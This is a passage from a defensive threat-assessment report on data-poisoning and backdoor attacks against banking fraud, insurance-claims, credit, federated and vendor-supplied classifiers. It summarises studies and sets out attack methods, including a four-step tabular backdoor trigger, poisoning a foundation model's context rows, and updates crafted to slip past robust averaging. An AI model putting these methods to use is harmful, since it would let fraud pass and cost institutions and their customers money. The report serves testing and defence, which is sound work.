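The tester can also check the decision boundary more directly, by scoring the same transfers with the final models from runs C and D. The transfers are those that the attacker submitted in the last round of run D, with their features exactly as the bank computed them. Suppose the poisoned model accepts 31 of 40 such transfers and the clean one accepts 24. If the poisoned model accepts everything that the clean one does, poisoning accounts for seven of the 31 acceptances. This check needs no further simulation, and planned increases can't distort it because both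 models score identical transfers.

### Stronger attacks

An attacker could steal more than Paladini and colleagues reported. Their attacker chose only the number, amounts and times of the transfers, and assigned the other details more or less at random. Ventura's attacker also chose the recipient's account, the internet address, the network and whether the transfer needed confirmation by text message. If the surrogate rejected a draft transfer, the attacker could change some of these details instead of reducing the amount. Ventura's surrogate was also stronger, because it combined twenty models trained on different samples of the data.

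With these changes, a conservative black-box attacker took about €1.7 million from 15 customers when the random forest was retrained weekly. The comparable attacker in the earlier experiment took €41,995 from 30 customers. The two studies used different victims, features and rules for raising the amounts, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to better disguise. A bank should test its detector against an attacker who chooses the connection as well as the amount, because criminals can often control both.

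Ventura also compared the profit from raising the number of transfers, their value, or both. Against a random forest retrained weekly, a gray-box attacker stole €2.18 million from customers with Italian recipients by raising both, €1.92 million by raising only the value, and €1.25 million by raising only the number. Sending many transfers of an ordinary size was the least profitable approach in most cases. A test that varies only the number of poisoned rows could therefore miss the attacks that steal the most money.

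Romeo's thesis, *Improving poisoning attacks against banking fraud detection systems*, which has the same title as Ventura's, reports an attack that stole up to 5,092% more than the existing one, or about 52 times as much. The new attack was also more likely to be discovered, and finding transfers that would pass the detector took more effort. The percentage may be so large partly because the existing attack stole little, so a bank should check the amounts in euros before judging how serious the threat is.

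More mathematically sophisticated attacks don't always work better. A thesis by Biarese adapted attacks that follow a model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the score fastest. Except when the attacker had full knowledge, these attacks stole much less than attacks that propose transfers and check the model's output. This is probably because gradient attacks need a surrogate with a gradient, and those surrogates were less accurate. The simpler method is probably good enough for a first internal test.

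### Customers who are easier to defraud

Paladini and colleagues average their results over thirty random victims, which can hide large differences between customers. Ventura reports results separately for customers who send money within Italy and those who send it abroad. The published percentages imply that there were eleven customers in the first group and four in the second.

In the conservative black-box attack on the random forest with weekly retraining, the thief took about €151,000 from each customer with Italian recipients and €13,000 from each customer with foreign ones. The support vector machine and the logistic regression stopped every fraud against customers with foreign recipients. Ventura explains that the detectors rate foreign transfers as more suspicious from the start and give more weight to the recipient's account when scoring them.

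The logistic regression's results show how an average can hide heavy losses in one group. The model blocked all the foreign frauds in that test but failed to stop frauds that took €1.6 million from domestic customers, nearly as much as with the random forest. A bank that tested it mostly on foreign transfers would have thought it the safest model. A threat model should therefore report results by customer group, separating at least domestic from foreign transfers and high spenders from low spenders.

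A simulation needs a separate group for customers who rarely make transfers. Carminati and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than five transfers in the data, so their results don't cover these accounts. An attacker has few habits to imitate on such accounts, but the detector has equally little history for recognising an impostor.

### Assumptions a bank should change

In the simulation by Paladini and colleagues, the assumption that helps the attacker most is that customers never complain. The bank protects a victim only if the detector flags a transfer, but customers who lose thousands of euros would often notice within two months. A bank can correct this by drawing a complaint date for each fraud from its own records. On that date, the simulated bank freezes the account and relabels the attacker's earlier transfers as fraud, and the next retraining uses the corrected labels. This change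 would probably hurt a patient attacker most, because it shortens their access to the account.

The surrogate also had an unusual advantage because the attacker trained it on older transfers from the same bank, so it learned from similar customers and habits. Both research teams acknowledge this. Someone with data from a bank in another country might do much worse, while an insider with a recent copy of the records might do better. A bank can estimate how much the data source matters by training one surrogate on its own old data and another on a subsidiary's data or artificial data.

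The detectors learned about fraud mostly from the generated examples, and Ventura warns that generating these differently would probably have produced very different results. A bank with several years of confirmed frauds should use those instead, and use generated ones only for schemes it hasn't yet seen.

Some of the stolen amounts are also hard to believe. Ventura's white-box attacker took about €8.7 million from the eleven customers with Italian recipients when the random forest was retrained weekly, an average of nearly €800,000 each. Neither study lists account balances among its data fields, so the simulated thief may have been stealing money the victims didn't have. The tester should cap each theft at the customer's real balance and apply the bank's daily transfer limit.

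Finally, the transfers are more than a decade old, and the later set covers only four months. This limited the simulated attack to eight weeks, which is too short to show whether a patient attacker would eventually overtake a greedy one. A bank with two years of records can simulate the attack for six months or longer, using its actual label delays and retraining dates.

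## Testing insurance, credit and shared models

The attacker in the payment simulations can make dozens of transfers and soon learn which ones the bank accepted. Other financial classifiers rarely give an attacker so many chances. A policyholder may claim once in several years, a lender may take months to learn whether a loan was sound, and a model shared by several banks is trained on far more data than one thief could supply. A tester therefore needs to simulate a different attacker for each kind of model.

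| Model | Attacker | Objective | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's claims model | A claims handler working with a fraud ring | The insurer pays the ring's claims without investigating | Labels on the handler's own cases |
| Lender's credit model | A loan broker, or a contractor who prepares the training data | Chosen applicants get loans the lender would otherwise refuse | The broker: what applicants declare. The contractor: whole rows and their labels |
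| Model that reads labelled examples when it predicts | Someone who can edit the stored examples | Frauds with a trigger pass | The examples and their labels |
| Model that several banks train together | An intruder in one bank's systems | Certain frauds pass at the other banks | That bank's contribution to training |
| Bought-in model | An intruder at the vendor | Chosen frauds pass at every client bank | The model or its training data |

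### Insurance claims

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) flipped labels in a dataset of one million insurance claims and trained a random forest to detect fraud.

| Measure | Clean labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Recall (share of frauds caught) | 88% | 47% |
| Precision (share of alerts that are real frauds) | 79% | 38% |
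| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 2.8% |

It isn't clear how many labels they flipped. One passage gives the amount as 5% of the fraud labels, and another as 5% of both the fraud and the non-fraud labels. If 2% of the claims were fraudulent, the first would mean 1,000 flipped labels and the second 50,000.

The results for the poisoned model also contradict each other. If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, then

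accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false-positive rate)

The reported accuracy requires *p* to be about 45%, whereas the reported precision requires about 3.5%. With 3.5% fraud, the accuracy would have been about 95%, a much smaller fall. Some of the damage may also come from errors in the test data. The researchers describe poisoning the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so some of the test labels may have been wrong too. A model that correctly classified a claim with a flipped label would then have been scored as wrong.

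Random label flips don't usually reduce a random forest's performance as much as the fall in recall from 88% to 47% reported here. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments on images, flipping 20% of the labels lowered one random forest's accuracy by less than a percentage point. An insurer shouldn't use the fall in recall to estimate its own risk. According to the insurance paper's abstract, defences also raised accuracy by an average of 15–20%, but the results section describes no defended model.

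Kure and colleagues don't say who the attacker would be. Few people could flip labels at random throughout an insurer's records, and few would gain anything by it. Random flips resemble careless record-keeping more than an attack. A corrupt claims handler, for example, would flip only the labels that help an accomplice.

Suppose an insurer has 20,000 known frauds on file, 60 of them from one repair garage, and a claims handler records 30 of those 60 as honest. That changes only 0.15% of all the fraud labels but half of those for the garage, so the model's overall recall may barely change. The tester should therefore measure recall on the garage's later claims, using test labels that a second investigator has confirmed, and compare the result with the effect of flipping 30 labels at random.

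Wrong labels may also last longer in insurance than in payments, where cardholders' complaints correct some of them. When a policyholder exaggerates a claim, the victim is the insurer, which has already decided to pay, so no one else is likely to report it. Testers therefore have no equivalent of the complaint dates that improve a payment simulation, and they should assume that most wrong labels stay in the data unless an audit finds them.

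### Hiding a trigger in a loan application

The trigger for a backdoor in an image classifier can be a small coloured patch. An attacker cannot add a patch to a loan file, because each row is a set of separate values such as income, occupation and loan purpose. The trigger must instead be made of values that look ordinary in their own columns.

Numbers are easy to adjust slightly, but categories aren't, since no occupation is "slightly more" than another. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, solve this by temporarily replacing each category with a number based on how common it is:

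r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of rows in the category, and c_max is the number in the most common one. If a file contains 601 homeowners, 301 tenants and 101 people living with family, the three categories become 0, 0.5 and 0.83. The attack then has four steps:

1. Train a model on the converted table.
2. Search for one set of changes that pushes almost any row towards the attacker's chosen class, while keeping the row close to the most common values.
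3. Round each changed category to a real one, and keep each number within the range already seen in its column.
4. Make these changes to between 1% and 10% of the training rows, give those rows the attacker's label, and convert the table back to its original form.

Tajalli and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets and four kinds of model. The table shows the results with 2% of the rows poisoned for XGBoost, the tree-based model most like those that banks use. They designed the trigger on a different model, so the attacker did not need to know anything about the victim's model.

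| Dataset | Rows | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison | Attack success | Attack success if the attacker has only 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 32,561 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Bank marketing | 11,162 | 85.3% | 84.5% | 97.3% | 82.7% |
| Forest cover | 588,892 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Card fraud | 284,807 | 99.95% | 99.96% | 99.97% | 99.87% |

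The attack also succeeded 100% of the time on the fifth dataset, from particle physics. With 1% of the rows poisoned, the success rate was still above 90% in most cases. On Google's AutoML, a commercial service that builds a model from a customer's table, the attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, and the service gave no warning.

In the card-fraud row, the attacker's chosen class is "fraud", so the trigger makes honest payments look fraudulent, which would not help a thief get payments through. Tajalli and colleagues report 99.87% success in the opposite direction, which would help. But 99.8% of the payments in this dataset are legitimate, and an unpoisoned model would classify nearly all of them as legitimate anyway.

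The success rate probably counts every row with the trigger, including rows that already belonged to the chosen class. When one defence removed the "fraud" backdoor from a neural network, the backdoor's reported success rate fell to 0.15%, which is close to the share of real frauds in the data. If the rate does include those rows, the 99.87% figure is almost no evidence that the trigger can hide a fraud. A bank should measure success only on known frauds, with and without the trigger.

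Attacking XGBoost didn't require the elaborate search. A crude trigger that put random but permitted values in some columns succeeded on 99.98% of the census rows and 99.73% of the bank-marketing rows, slightly more than CatBack did. This trigger is a sensible first test for a lender with limited time.

Testers should also repeat the measurement after each retraining. When the researchers altered a quarter of the census columns to imitate drift and retrained, attack success fell to 19% in one neural network but stayed at 99% in another.

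None of the five datasets contains loan decisions; the bank-marketing records show which customers accept a savings offer. To use such a backdoor against a lender, a borrower would have to control both the trigger in the new application and part of the training data, which is different from tidying up their finances to get a better score. Applicants choose the amount, term and purpose of the loan, and can lie about their income or job, but they can't set their credit bureau record or the features that the lender computes. If the lender had 50,000 past loans, poisoning even 1% of them would take 500 rows, all labelled as repaid, and an ordinary borrower supplies only one or two rows in total.

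A contractor who prepares the training table has access to every column and label, and so comes much closer to the simulated attacker. A broker is somewhere in between. The broker handles many applications and may influence what applicants declare, but the lender decides which applications to accept, and the borrowers' repayments determine the labels. If the lender waits 12 months before counting a loan as good, the broker's first poisoned row can't affect the model for at least a year.

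A lender should therefore run two versions of the test. In the contractor's version, the attacker may alter whole rows. In the broker's version, the attacker may change only declared fields, and a row enters the training data only if the current model would have approved the loan.

### Models that read examples when they predict

A tabular foundation model reads labelled rows, called its *context*, at prediction time. These rows serve as training data, so anyone who can add to them can poison the next prediction, even if the model's weights are frozen.

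Two groups of researchers published experiments on this in November 2026. Alparslan changed the answer for one chosen row by using a single mislabelled copy of it. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that works on any row containing the trigger. They used network traffic records, with hostile traffic in place of fraud, and gave two models a context of 2,000 rows, half hostile and half harmless. The table shows averages over five trials on one of their two datasets.

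| Change to the context | Result measured | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in 10 rows (0.5%) | Hostile traffic with the trigger that passes | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Backdoor in 20% of rows | Accuracy on ordinary traffic | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Hostile rows relabelled as harmless, at the 20% setting | Accuracy on ordinary traffic | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| 20% of rows chosen for being close to the other class, with correct labels | Accuracy on ordinary traffic | 99.6% | 99.7% |

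Ten rows were enough for the backdoor to work, while relabelling did little harm at low rates. Choosing which genuine rows went into the context did no consistent harm. This is mildly reassuring if an attacker can only influence that choice, but Nassiri and colleagues tested only one way of choosing rows and warn against generalising from it.

The backdoor would probably be harder to reproduce at a bank. The fixed trigger set some features to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check could catch. The models also classified more than 99% of the clean traffic correctly, so the two classes were much easier to tell apart than fraudulent and honest payments usually are.

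The experiments don't show that conventional models are safer either. XGBoost let through none of the hostile traffic containing the trigger, but the researchers had trained it only on clean rows. In the CatBack experiments, which did poison its training data, XGBoost was as easy to backdoor as the neural networks.

A bank's risk depends largely on how it selects past payments for the context. Suppose it has two million payments on file and picks 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 fraudulent ones at random. On average, the context would include only 0.15 of the account thief's 300 poisoned rows, so most contexts would contain none. If the bank instead picks the past payments most similar to the new one, the thief's earlier transfers to the same recipient could make up a large part of the context. The tester should use the bank's real selection method and report both how many poisoned rows enter the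 context and what effect they have.

### Models that several banks train together

Money launderers often spread payments over many banks so that each bank sees only a few unremarkable ones. Privacy law makes it hard for the banks to pool their records, but *federated learning* lets them train a shared model without doing so. A coordinator sends the current model to every bank. Each bank trains it further on its own data and returns an *update*, a list of changes to the model's weights. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the result to the model and begins another round.

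In *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, Panth and Nigam (2026) split a public dataset of card payments among ten simulated banks. The joint model caught 91% of frauds, against an average of 68% for models that each bank trained alone. This gain shows why joint training is appealing, though the simulated banks differ less than real banks do because their data came from a single dataset.

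The coordinator never receives the members' records, so it can't check their labels. It may not even see the separate updates, because someone with a bank's update can sometimes reconstruct the payments behind it. To prevent this, the members can hide their updates with random numbers that cancel out. Suppose three banks want to send 4, 6 and 5. Banks A and B agree on the secret number 70, A and C on 20, and B and C on 50. In each pair, the first bank adds the number and the second subtracts it:

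- A sends 4 + 70 + 20 = 94
- B sends 6 − 70 + 50 = −14
- C sends 5 − 20 − 50 = −65

The coordinator adds these up and gets 15, the correct total, without learning what any bank contributed.

A dishonest member can exploit this privacy. If nine banks send +1 for a weight and the tenth sends −19, the average becomes −1 and the weight moves in the wrong direction. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, note that one malicious member can push a plain average to any value. Zeng and colleagues list credit approval, fraud screening and money-laundering detection among the tasks at risk.

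Panth and Nigam add a check in which each bank sends a short code calculated from its update and a random challenge. If the code doesn't match the update, the coordinator rejects the update. This catches corrupted or clumsily altered updates. Panth and Nigam acknowledge that a harmful update still passes if the bank calculates the right code for it.

#### What robust averaging can do

*Robust averaging* limits the influence of extreme updates. For each weight, a *trimmed mean* discards the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, while a *median* takes the middle value. Either method would exclude the −19.

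An attacker can respond by sending a value that isn't extreme. Suppose the nine honest banks send −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Their median is 1. If the tenth bank sends −1, the median falls to 0.5, and its value doesn't reveal that it is dishonest, since an honest bank sent the same one. Fang and colleagues point out that differences between the members' data make harmful updates harder to detect. Banks with different customers and products will have very different data.

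*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) measured how well these methods protect the shared model when 20% of the members are malicious. Each malicious member works alone, calculating an honest update and then shifting it in the harmful direction by about as much as the shared model has been changing between rounds. The table shows the effect on a model that recognises handwritten digits.

| Method of combining updates | Accuracy without attack | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
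|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0% | 81.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 |

Robust averaging prevented most of the damage here, but it still lost 12 to 15 points, which would ruin a fraud detector. Several more complicated defences lost about 80 points. Only FLTrust remained effective across the datasets. It compares each update with one that the coordinator calculates from a small set of trusted data, so the banks would first have to agree on what data the coordinator may hold.

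These experiments may even overstate how well the defences work. Mouri and colleagues divided most of their datasets evenly among the members, which makes honest updates more similar than they would be among real banks.

The attack lowers accuracy for everyone, which a bank would have little reason to want, and 20% of a ten-bank group would be two banks. Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks unrealistic where every member is a vetted organisation. A better test would use an intruder inside one bank who aims only to get certain frauds past the others. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, simulated a backdoor attack closer to this. After each round, their attacker tests the new shared model to estimate whether the last harmful update had any effect, then makes the next one stronger or better disguised. This raised attack success by an average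 of 47% against nine robust methods on two datasets.

Privacy also conflicts with robust averaging. To trim or take a median, the coordinator has to see the separate updates, which the random numbers hide. Panth and Nigam suggest adding robust averaging later and applying it to the combined result, but a single total has no extremes to remove. Their system divides the banks into groups, so the coordinator could compare group totals. But with ten banks in groups of five, it would have only two totals and no way to tell which was wrong.

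A group of ten banks can test its shared model by simulating the members and giving one of them the attacker's objective. The test should divide the data as it is divided among the real banks, by region, product and type of customer, and measure how many of the attacker's chosen frauds go undetected at the other nine. It should also use the same privacy protection as the deployed system, because a defence that needs to see each bank's updates separately may work in a test without that protection but be impossible to deploy.

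### Bought-in models

A bank that buys its fraud detector depends on training data it has never seen. If an intruder at the vendor poisons the training data for the next version, every client that installs the update gets the same weakness. The intruder would probably want a backdoor that lets chosen payments through at all of these clients.

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, modelled the compromise of an AI vendor in an invented financial system of 60 vendors and 220 banks. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software. When the simulated attacker compromised one of the most important vendors, an average of 128 banks were impaired at the peak, compared with 71 for a mid-ranking vendor and 12 for a minor one. Doubling the vendors' repair time raised the average from 128 to 152. Leytes warns against reading any of these modelled numbers as a forecast for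 a real institution.

They are also a poor guide to poisoning, because the simulation treats a poisoned update, a service outage and a data theft as the same event. It also lets the compromise spread from one vendor to others that serve the same banks, with a 10% chance at each step, so that about 43 of the 60 vendors are compromised at the peak. A hacker might move between companies this way, but a poisoned fraud model doesn't compromise another vendor's model.

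A simpler calculation suits a poisoned update better. Suppose 50 banks use the same detector, and criminals attempt €10 million of fraud at each bank every month. The update raises the share of fraud that gets through from 20% to 25%. Each bank loses an extra €500,000 a month, which it might blame on bad luck or a new scam. Together the banks lose an extra €25 million a month. These amounts are invented, but a real bank can use its own figures and multiply the extra monthly loss by the number of months it usually takes to get reliable labels.

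The vendor may also train on payments from its clients. In that case a thief at one bank could in principle poison a model that other clients use, although the thief's rows would be a tiny part of the combined data. The bank should ask the vendor whose payments it trains on, who supplies the labels and how often it updates the model.

To test an update, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same recent payments, using labels the vendor has never handled, and compare the results for each group of customers. This could reveal a general loss of recall or a weakness affecting one group. It would probably miss a backdoor, since the test payments are unlikely to contain the trigger. To find out how much its checks would miss, the bank can ask the vendor for a test copy with a known backdoor. It can then give that copy to the staff who approve updates without telling them which version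 it is.

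## Judging how likely the attack is

The tests described so far measure what an attack could do if someone attempted it. Before paying for defences, a bank also needs to judge how likely an attempt is, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Whether fraudsters could do it at all

The main sceptics are Lunghi and colleagues, who think a bank's training data is too hard to reach, and its transactions too numerous, for fraudsters to poison its model. One of them works for the payments company Worldline, so their argument about volume deserves some weight, but they don't say how many transactions would be enough.

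A rough calculation suggests that the likelihood of an attack depends on the attacker's aim. It assumes that a bank has two million payments in its training data and, as before, that access to an account costs €50 and yields ten accepted frauds. Adding 3 poisoned rows for every 100 clean ones, the rate that badly damaged a linear spam classifier, would take 60,000 accepted frauds from 6,000 accounts and cost €300,000. The bank would surely notice 6,000 robbed customers. The account thief needs only 300 poisoned rows, which would take 30 accounts and cost €1,500.

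The main opposing evidence comes from simulations by Paladini and colleagues, in which large thefts involved about 200 accepted transfers or fewer. The largest thefts required complete knowledge of the detector, which the researchers consider hardly achievable at a real bank.

Those thefts don't settle the dispute, because the simulations included no run without poisoning. Lunghi and colleagues could accept every figure and still say that the simulations demonstrate evasion. There is also no independent replication. Ventura's thesis reported larger thefts, but Carminati and Zanero, who co-wrote the original study, supervised it.

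Both sides assume that a fraudster can't edit the bank's records. Lunghi and colleagues also expect fraudsters to probe a detector, for example by compromising many cards and sacrificing some of them to learn which payments pass. The two sides disagree about how much a few hundred accepted frauds change the next model. A bank can measure that effect on its own detector with the four-run comparison. Until then, it can assume that this kind of poisoning is less common than successful evasion, since the fraudster has to evade the detector first.

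### Attacks on classifiers in use

The clearest first-hand account comes from Google. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that criminals try to poison working classifiers, but weak evidence of how often they succeed, because Bursztein doesn't say how much any of the attempts affected the filter.

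Gmail was also an easier target than a bank. The "not spam" button gave spammers direct influence over labels, and email accounts cost them very little. *The War Against Spam*, an older Google paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes spammers who used programs to create thousands of accounts and had people solve the sign-up puzzles. Banks make this harder by checking who their customers are. But if a bank lets customers confirm suspicious payments in its app, anyone who takes over an account has a similar button, so the bank should find out whether those confirmations become training labels.

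Taylor and colleagues also describe a problem very similar to the one default labels cause in fraud detection. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless choice of training examples could teach the filter that most of it is legitimate. Google used several rules of thumb to reduce this problem when it sampled messages for training.

The security company Kaspersky ranks the threats differently from Lunghi and colleagues. Its publication Securelist rates poisoning as far more dangerous than evasion for one of the company's spam models, because the model is only one part of a larger system and attackers can't interact with it directly. But Securelist's example of a real attack is the one on Gmail, so it doesn't add a second documented case.

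Malware detection is another possible target, because security companies learn from shared collections of samples, and an attacker could submit misleading ones. First-hand evidence that this has happened is hard to find. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), one survey respondent described a similar case, in which a new model performed worse than the previous one because a single family of malware was too common in the data. The respondent said the cause was a badly configured filter, not an attack.

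Bursztein reports that criminals can pay underground services to test malware against all the antivirus products before using it. This makes the surrogate model in the bank simulations more believable, since criminals evidently value testing an attack in advance. The comparison is imperfect, however, because anyone can buy antivirus software but not a bank's fraud detector.

None of these sources describes a verified case of someone poisoning a classifier at a bank, lender or insurer.

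### How much the silence tells us

The absence of a verified case would be stronger evidence that these attacks are rare if victims usually recognised and reported them. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with new ones and still had only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. The published reports omitted so much about the companies and their systems that the researchers couldn't properly study the attackers' motives. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that reporting of such incidents still lacked practical standards. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, organisations still have no clear way to detect attacks on a model's integrity, trace who was responsible or repair the damage.

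A bank has reasons to keep an attack quiet, including its reputation and the risk of imitators. It may also never detect the attack. Paladini and colleagues point out that poisoning can be so slow that a fall in performance becomes visible only after a long time and many fraudulent transactions. By then, the bank would naturally attribute the fall to drift. The fraud department will probably have recorded each theft as an ordinary account takeover, without checking how it affected the next model's training.

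Suppose that banks recognise one poisoning attack in five and disclose one in ten of those. Each attack then has a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that none has become public is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, after 20 attacks, and less than 2% after 200. At these invented rates, the lack of public cases is compatible with a handful of attacks but hard to reconcile with hundreds.

### What practitioners report

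Surveys avoid some of this secrecy because answers are usually anonymous, but they have mostly asked people what they fear, which is a poor measure of how often attacks happen.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, two of them banks. Asked which attack would affect them most, ten chose poisoning, more than chose any other. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the answers may partly reflect the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting abusive messages within a day. One financial technology firm in the study mentioned Tay when explaining its worries. Most of the security engineers interviewed had no means of detecting an attack on a model.

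The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues is more useful because it covered practitioners' experience. Of 139 practitioners, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. When asked for details, many of them described data breaches or other ordinary security problems, and only two described poisoning. One of those two answers was vague, and the other concerned a partner company's staff, who feared that automation would replace them and were delaying or sabotaging the labelling of training data.

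Two cases among 139 respondents is 1.4%. With a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The uncertainty here is greater because the researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts and online groups. Only about seven respondents (5%) worked in finance or insurance. Even if none of them had ever seen poisoning, the true share in the industry could still be as high as a third.

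A larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners about access to their data and models. Of the respondents, 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. The researchers conclude that academic work assumes attackers have more access than is realistic. The attacker altered 10–30% of the training data in 13 of the 16 poisoning papers they considered, and more than 30% in the other three.

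This supports Lunghi and colleagues on large-scale poisoning. It is much weaker evidence about an account thief, who alters 0.015% of the data in the example and never needs access to the database. The questionnaire also grouped a company's clients with its employees, separately from third parties, so a bank could truthfully answer that no third party can reach its training data even if it adds its customers' payments to that data every day.

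The newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is too small to help judge how likely the attack is. It covered 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in cybersecurity were more worried about attacks on machine learning, but this may reflect their training as much as the danger.

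Forecasts for banks need similar caution. In the Russian newspaper article *Интеллекту тесно в банках* (Kommersant, 2026), security specialists predict that 5–10% of targeted attacks on banks in 2026 will involve AI systems. One security company expects poisoning to be among the main methods. But the percentage also covers attacks on chatbots, and some of the forecasters work in an industry that sells protection. Deceiving people and planting malware still work and take less effort, according to the same article, which is a good reason to expect few such attacks.

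### Borrowers who adapt to the score

People also change their behaviour in response to a model without attacking it. For *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) spent nine months in Nairobi studying how Kenyan lenders build credit scores from sources such as mobile-money records. Drawing on earlier research, they report that borrowers change SIM cards, which lenders use to identify them, or repay one digital loan by borrowing elsewhere. A new SIM card may separate a borrower from a record of missed payments, and a refinanced loan looks like a repaid one, so either could raise the borrower's score with the next lender. The paper cites work that treats such "gaming" as a normal part of any scoring system.

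The borrower wants a loan from the current model and isn't trying to influence the next one, so this is a change in the model's inputs, and closer to evasion than to poisoning when it involves deception. It can still damage the training data. If 1,000 borrowers repay a lender with money borrowed from its competitors, the lender records 1,000 good loans and may learn to approve people whose debts are growing. Those labels are correct because the lender was repaid, so checking them won't reveal the problem.

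The same behaviour would become poisoning if a loan broker organised it to change the model. The broker might pay off a batch of small loans so that the retrained model would approve later applicants with the same declared job and loan purpose. A lender should expect many borrowers acting on their own for every such broker, because each borrower gains immediately, while the broker has to spend money and wait for retraining.

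### Incident figures with no traceable source

Precise figures on poisoning at banks are easy to find online, but some are unsuitable for a threat model. Ganda's online article *Understanding Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures for Machine Learning* states that Microsoft discovered an attack on a fraud detection system in March 2024. The attackers had supposedly inserted 340,000 records and got $12 million of fraud past the system. The article also says IBM found that poisoning affects 23% of production models a year and costs financial firms an average of $340 million.

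The article lists a Microsoft blog post among its sources, but a search for the incident finds no first-hand account. The numbers are also suspicious because they match more neatly than real statistics from unrelated companies usually do. Besides the 340,000 records and the $340 million, the article says Microsoft monitors 340 measures of model behaviour. The 23% figure is repeated as a 23% rise in confidence scores and again as 23 compromised models, found among "2,300+" at financial institutions.

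Other figures come from fiction that someone could easily mistake for news. A training exercise by Nexus SecOps describes a fictional attack in which a bank's poisoned credit model approved 847 fraudulent applications worth $31.2 million. The figures would look real if someone copied them without the web address, which ends in "example.com". Before using an incident, a reviewer should look for a statement from the institution, a regulator, a court or an investigator who had access to the system.

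### Rating the three attackers

The ratings below are judgements, because there are no reliable figures for how often these attacks happen. They apply to a large retail bank over one year and cover the account thief, insider and data vendor whose access and budgets are given in the earlier threat models.

| | Account thief | Insider who labels cases | Compromised data vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data from this source enters training | Almost certain | Possible | Unlikely |
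| Someone deliberately tries to steer the model | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Harm if the attack works | Larger thefts from accounts the group controls | An accomplice's frauds pass until the bank corrects the labels | Frauds from chosen devices pass, even after the break-in ends |
| Rating | Medium | Medium | Low |

Deliberate poisoning is unlikely in all three cases because each attacker has an easier crime to commit. The thief can simply steal, the insider can clear an accomplice's payment, and the intruder at the vendor can send a low-risk score for the accomplice's device. Poisoning is worth the extra trouble only to someone who wants the benefit to grow or to continue after they lose access.

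The account thief still rates medium because the poisoning takes no extra effort and can happen whether or not the thief intends it. How much loss the poisoning causes is unproven. If a bank does the four-run comparison with realistic complaint dates and finds that training on accepted frauds adds almost nothing to the theft, it can change this rating to low.

Far fewer people could carry out the insider's attack, and access logs may identify them. But the insider controls labels directly, and 120 wrong labels would affect 2% of the known frauds in the example. The sabotage that Grosse and colleagues' respondent described also came from data labellers, although they wanted to protect their jobs rather than help a thief. The rating should be higher at a bank where one analyst's decision becomes a training label without a second check.

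The vendor attack needs a break-in, knowledge of how the bank uses the scores, and accomplices ready to make payments from the chosen devices. An intruder with that much access could probably make money sooner by stealing the data. The low rating applies only to a vendor that supplies a single feature. A vendor that trains the whole detector deserves at least a medium rating, because one poisoned update could weaken every client's defences at once. Outside models are common enough for this to matter. In Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey, 48.1% of the practitioners said they took models from third parties and trained them further.

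## Choosing defences

A bank that accepts these ratings should first fund defences against the account thief and the insider. It will probably need a different defence for each, because the thief adds legitimate-looking payments that the bank then labels, while the insider changes the labels on other people's payments.

| Defence | What it assumes | Main cost | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
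| Second checks on labels | The second analyst is honest and can recognise the fraud | Analysts' time | The account thief, whose payments no analyst labelled |
| Holding payments back from training | Victims complain before the hold ends | The model learns about changed habits later | A thief whose victims never check their statements |
| Removing unusual training examples | Poison looks different from honest data | The model loses rare but genuine examples | A thief who imitates the victim |
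| A vote among many separately trained models | The attacker has fewer examples than the vote can absorb | Each model learns from few frauds | Anyone with a few hundred poisoned examples |
| Training on simulated frauds | Real attacks resemble the simulated ones | More false alarms | A thief who imitates details that the simulation leaves out |

### Controlling who can write data and labels

The NIST (2025) taxonomy calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. It suggests reducing the risk with access controls, checks on the data, and records of where the data came from and whether anyone has altered it.

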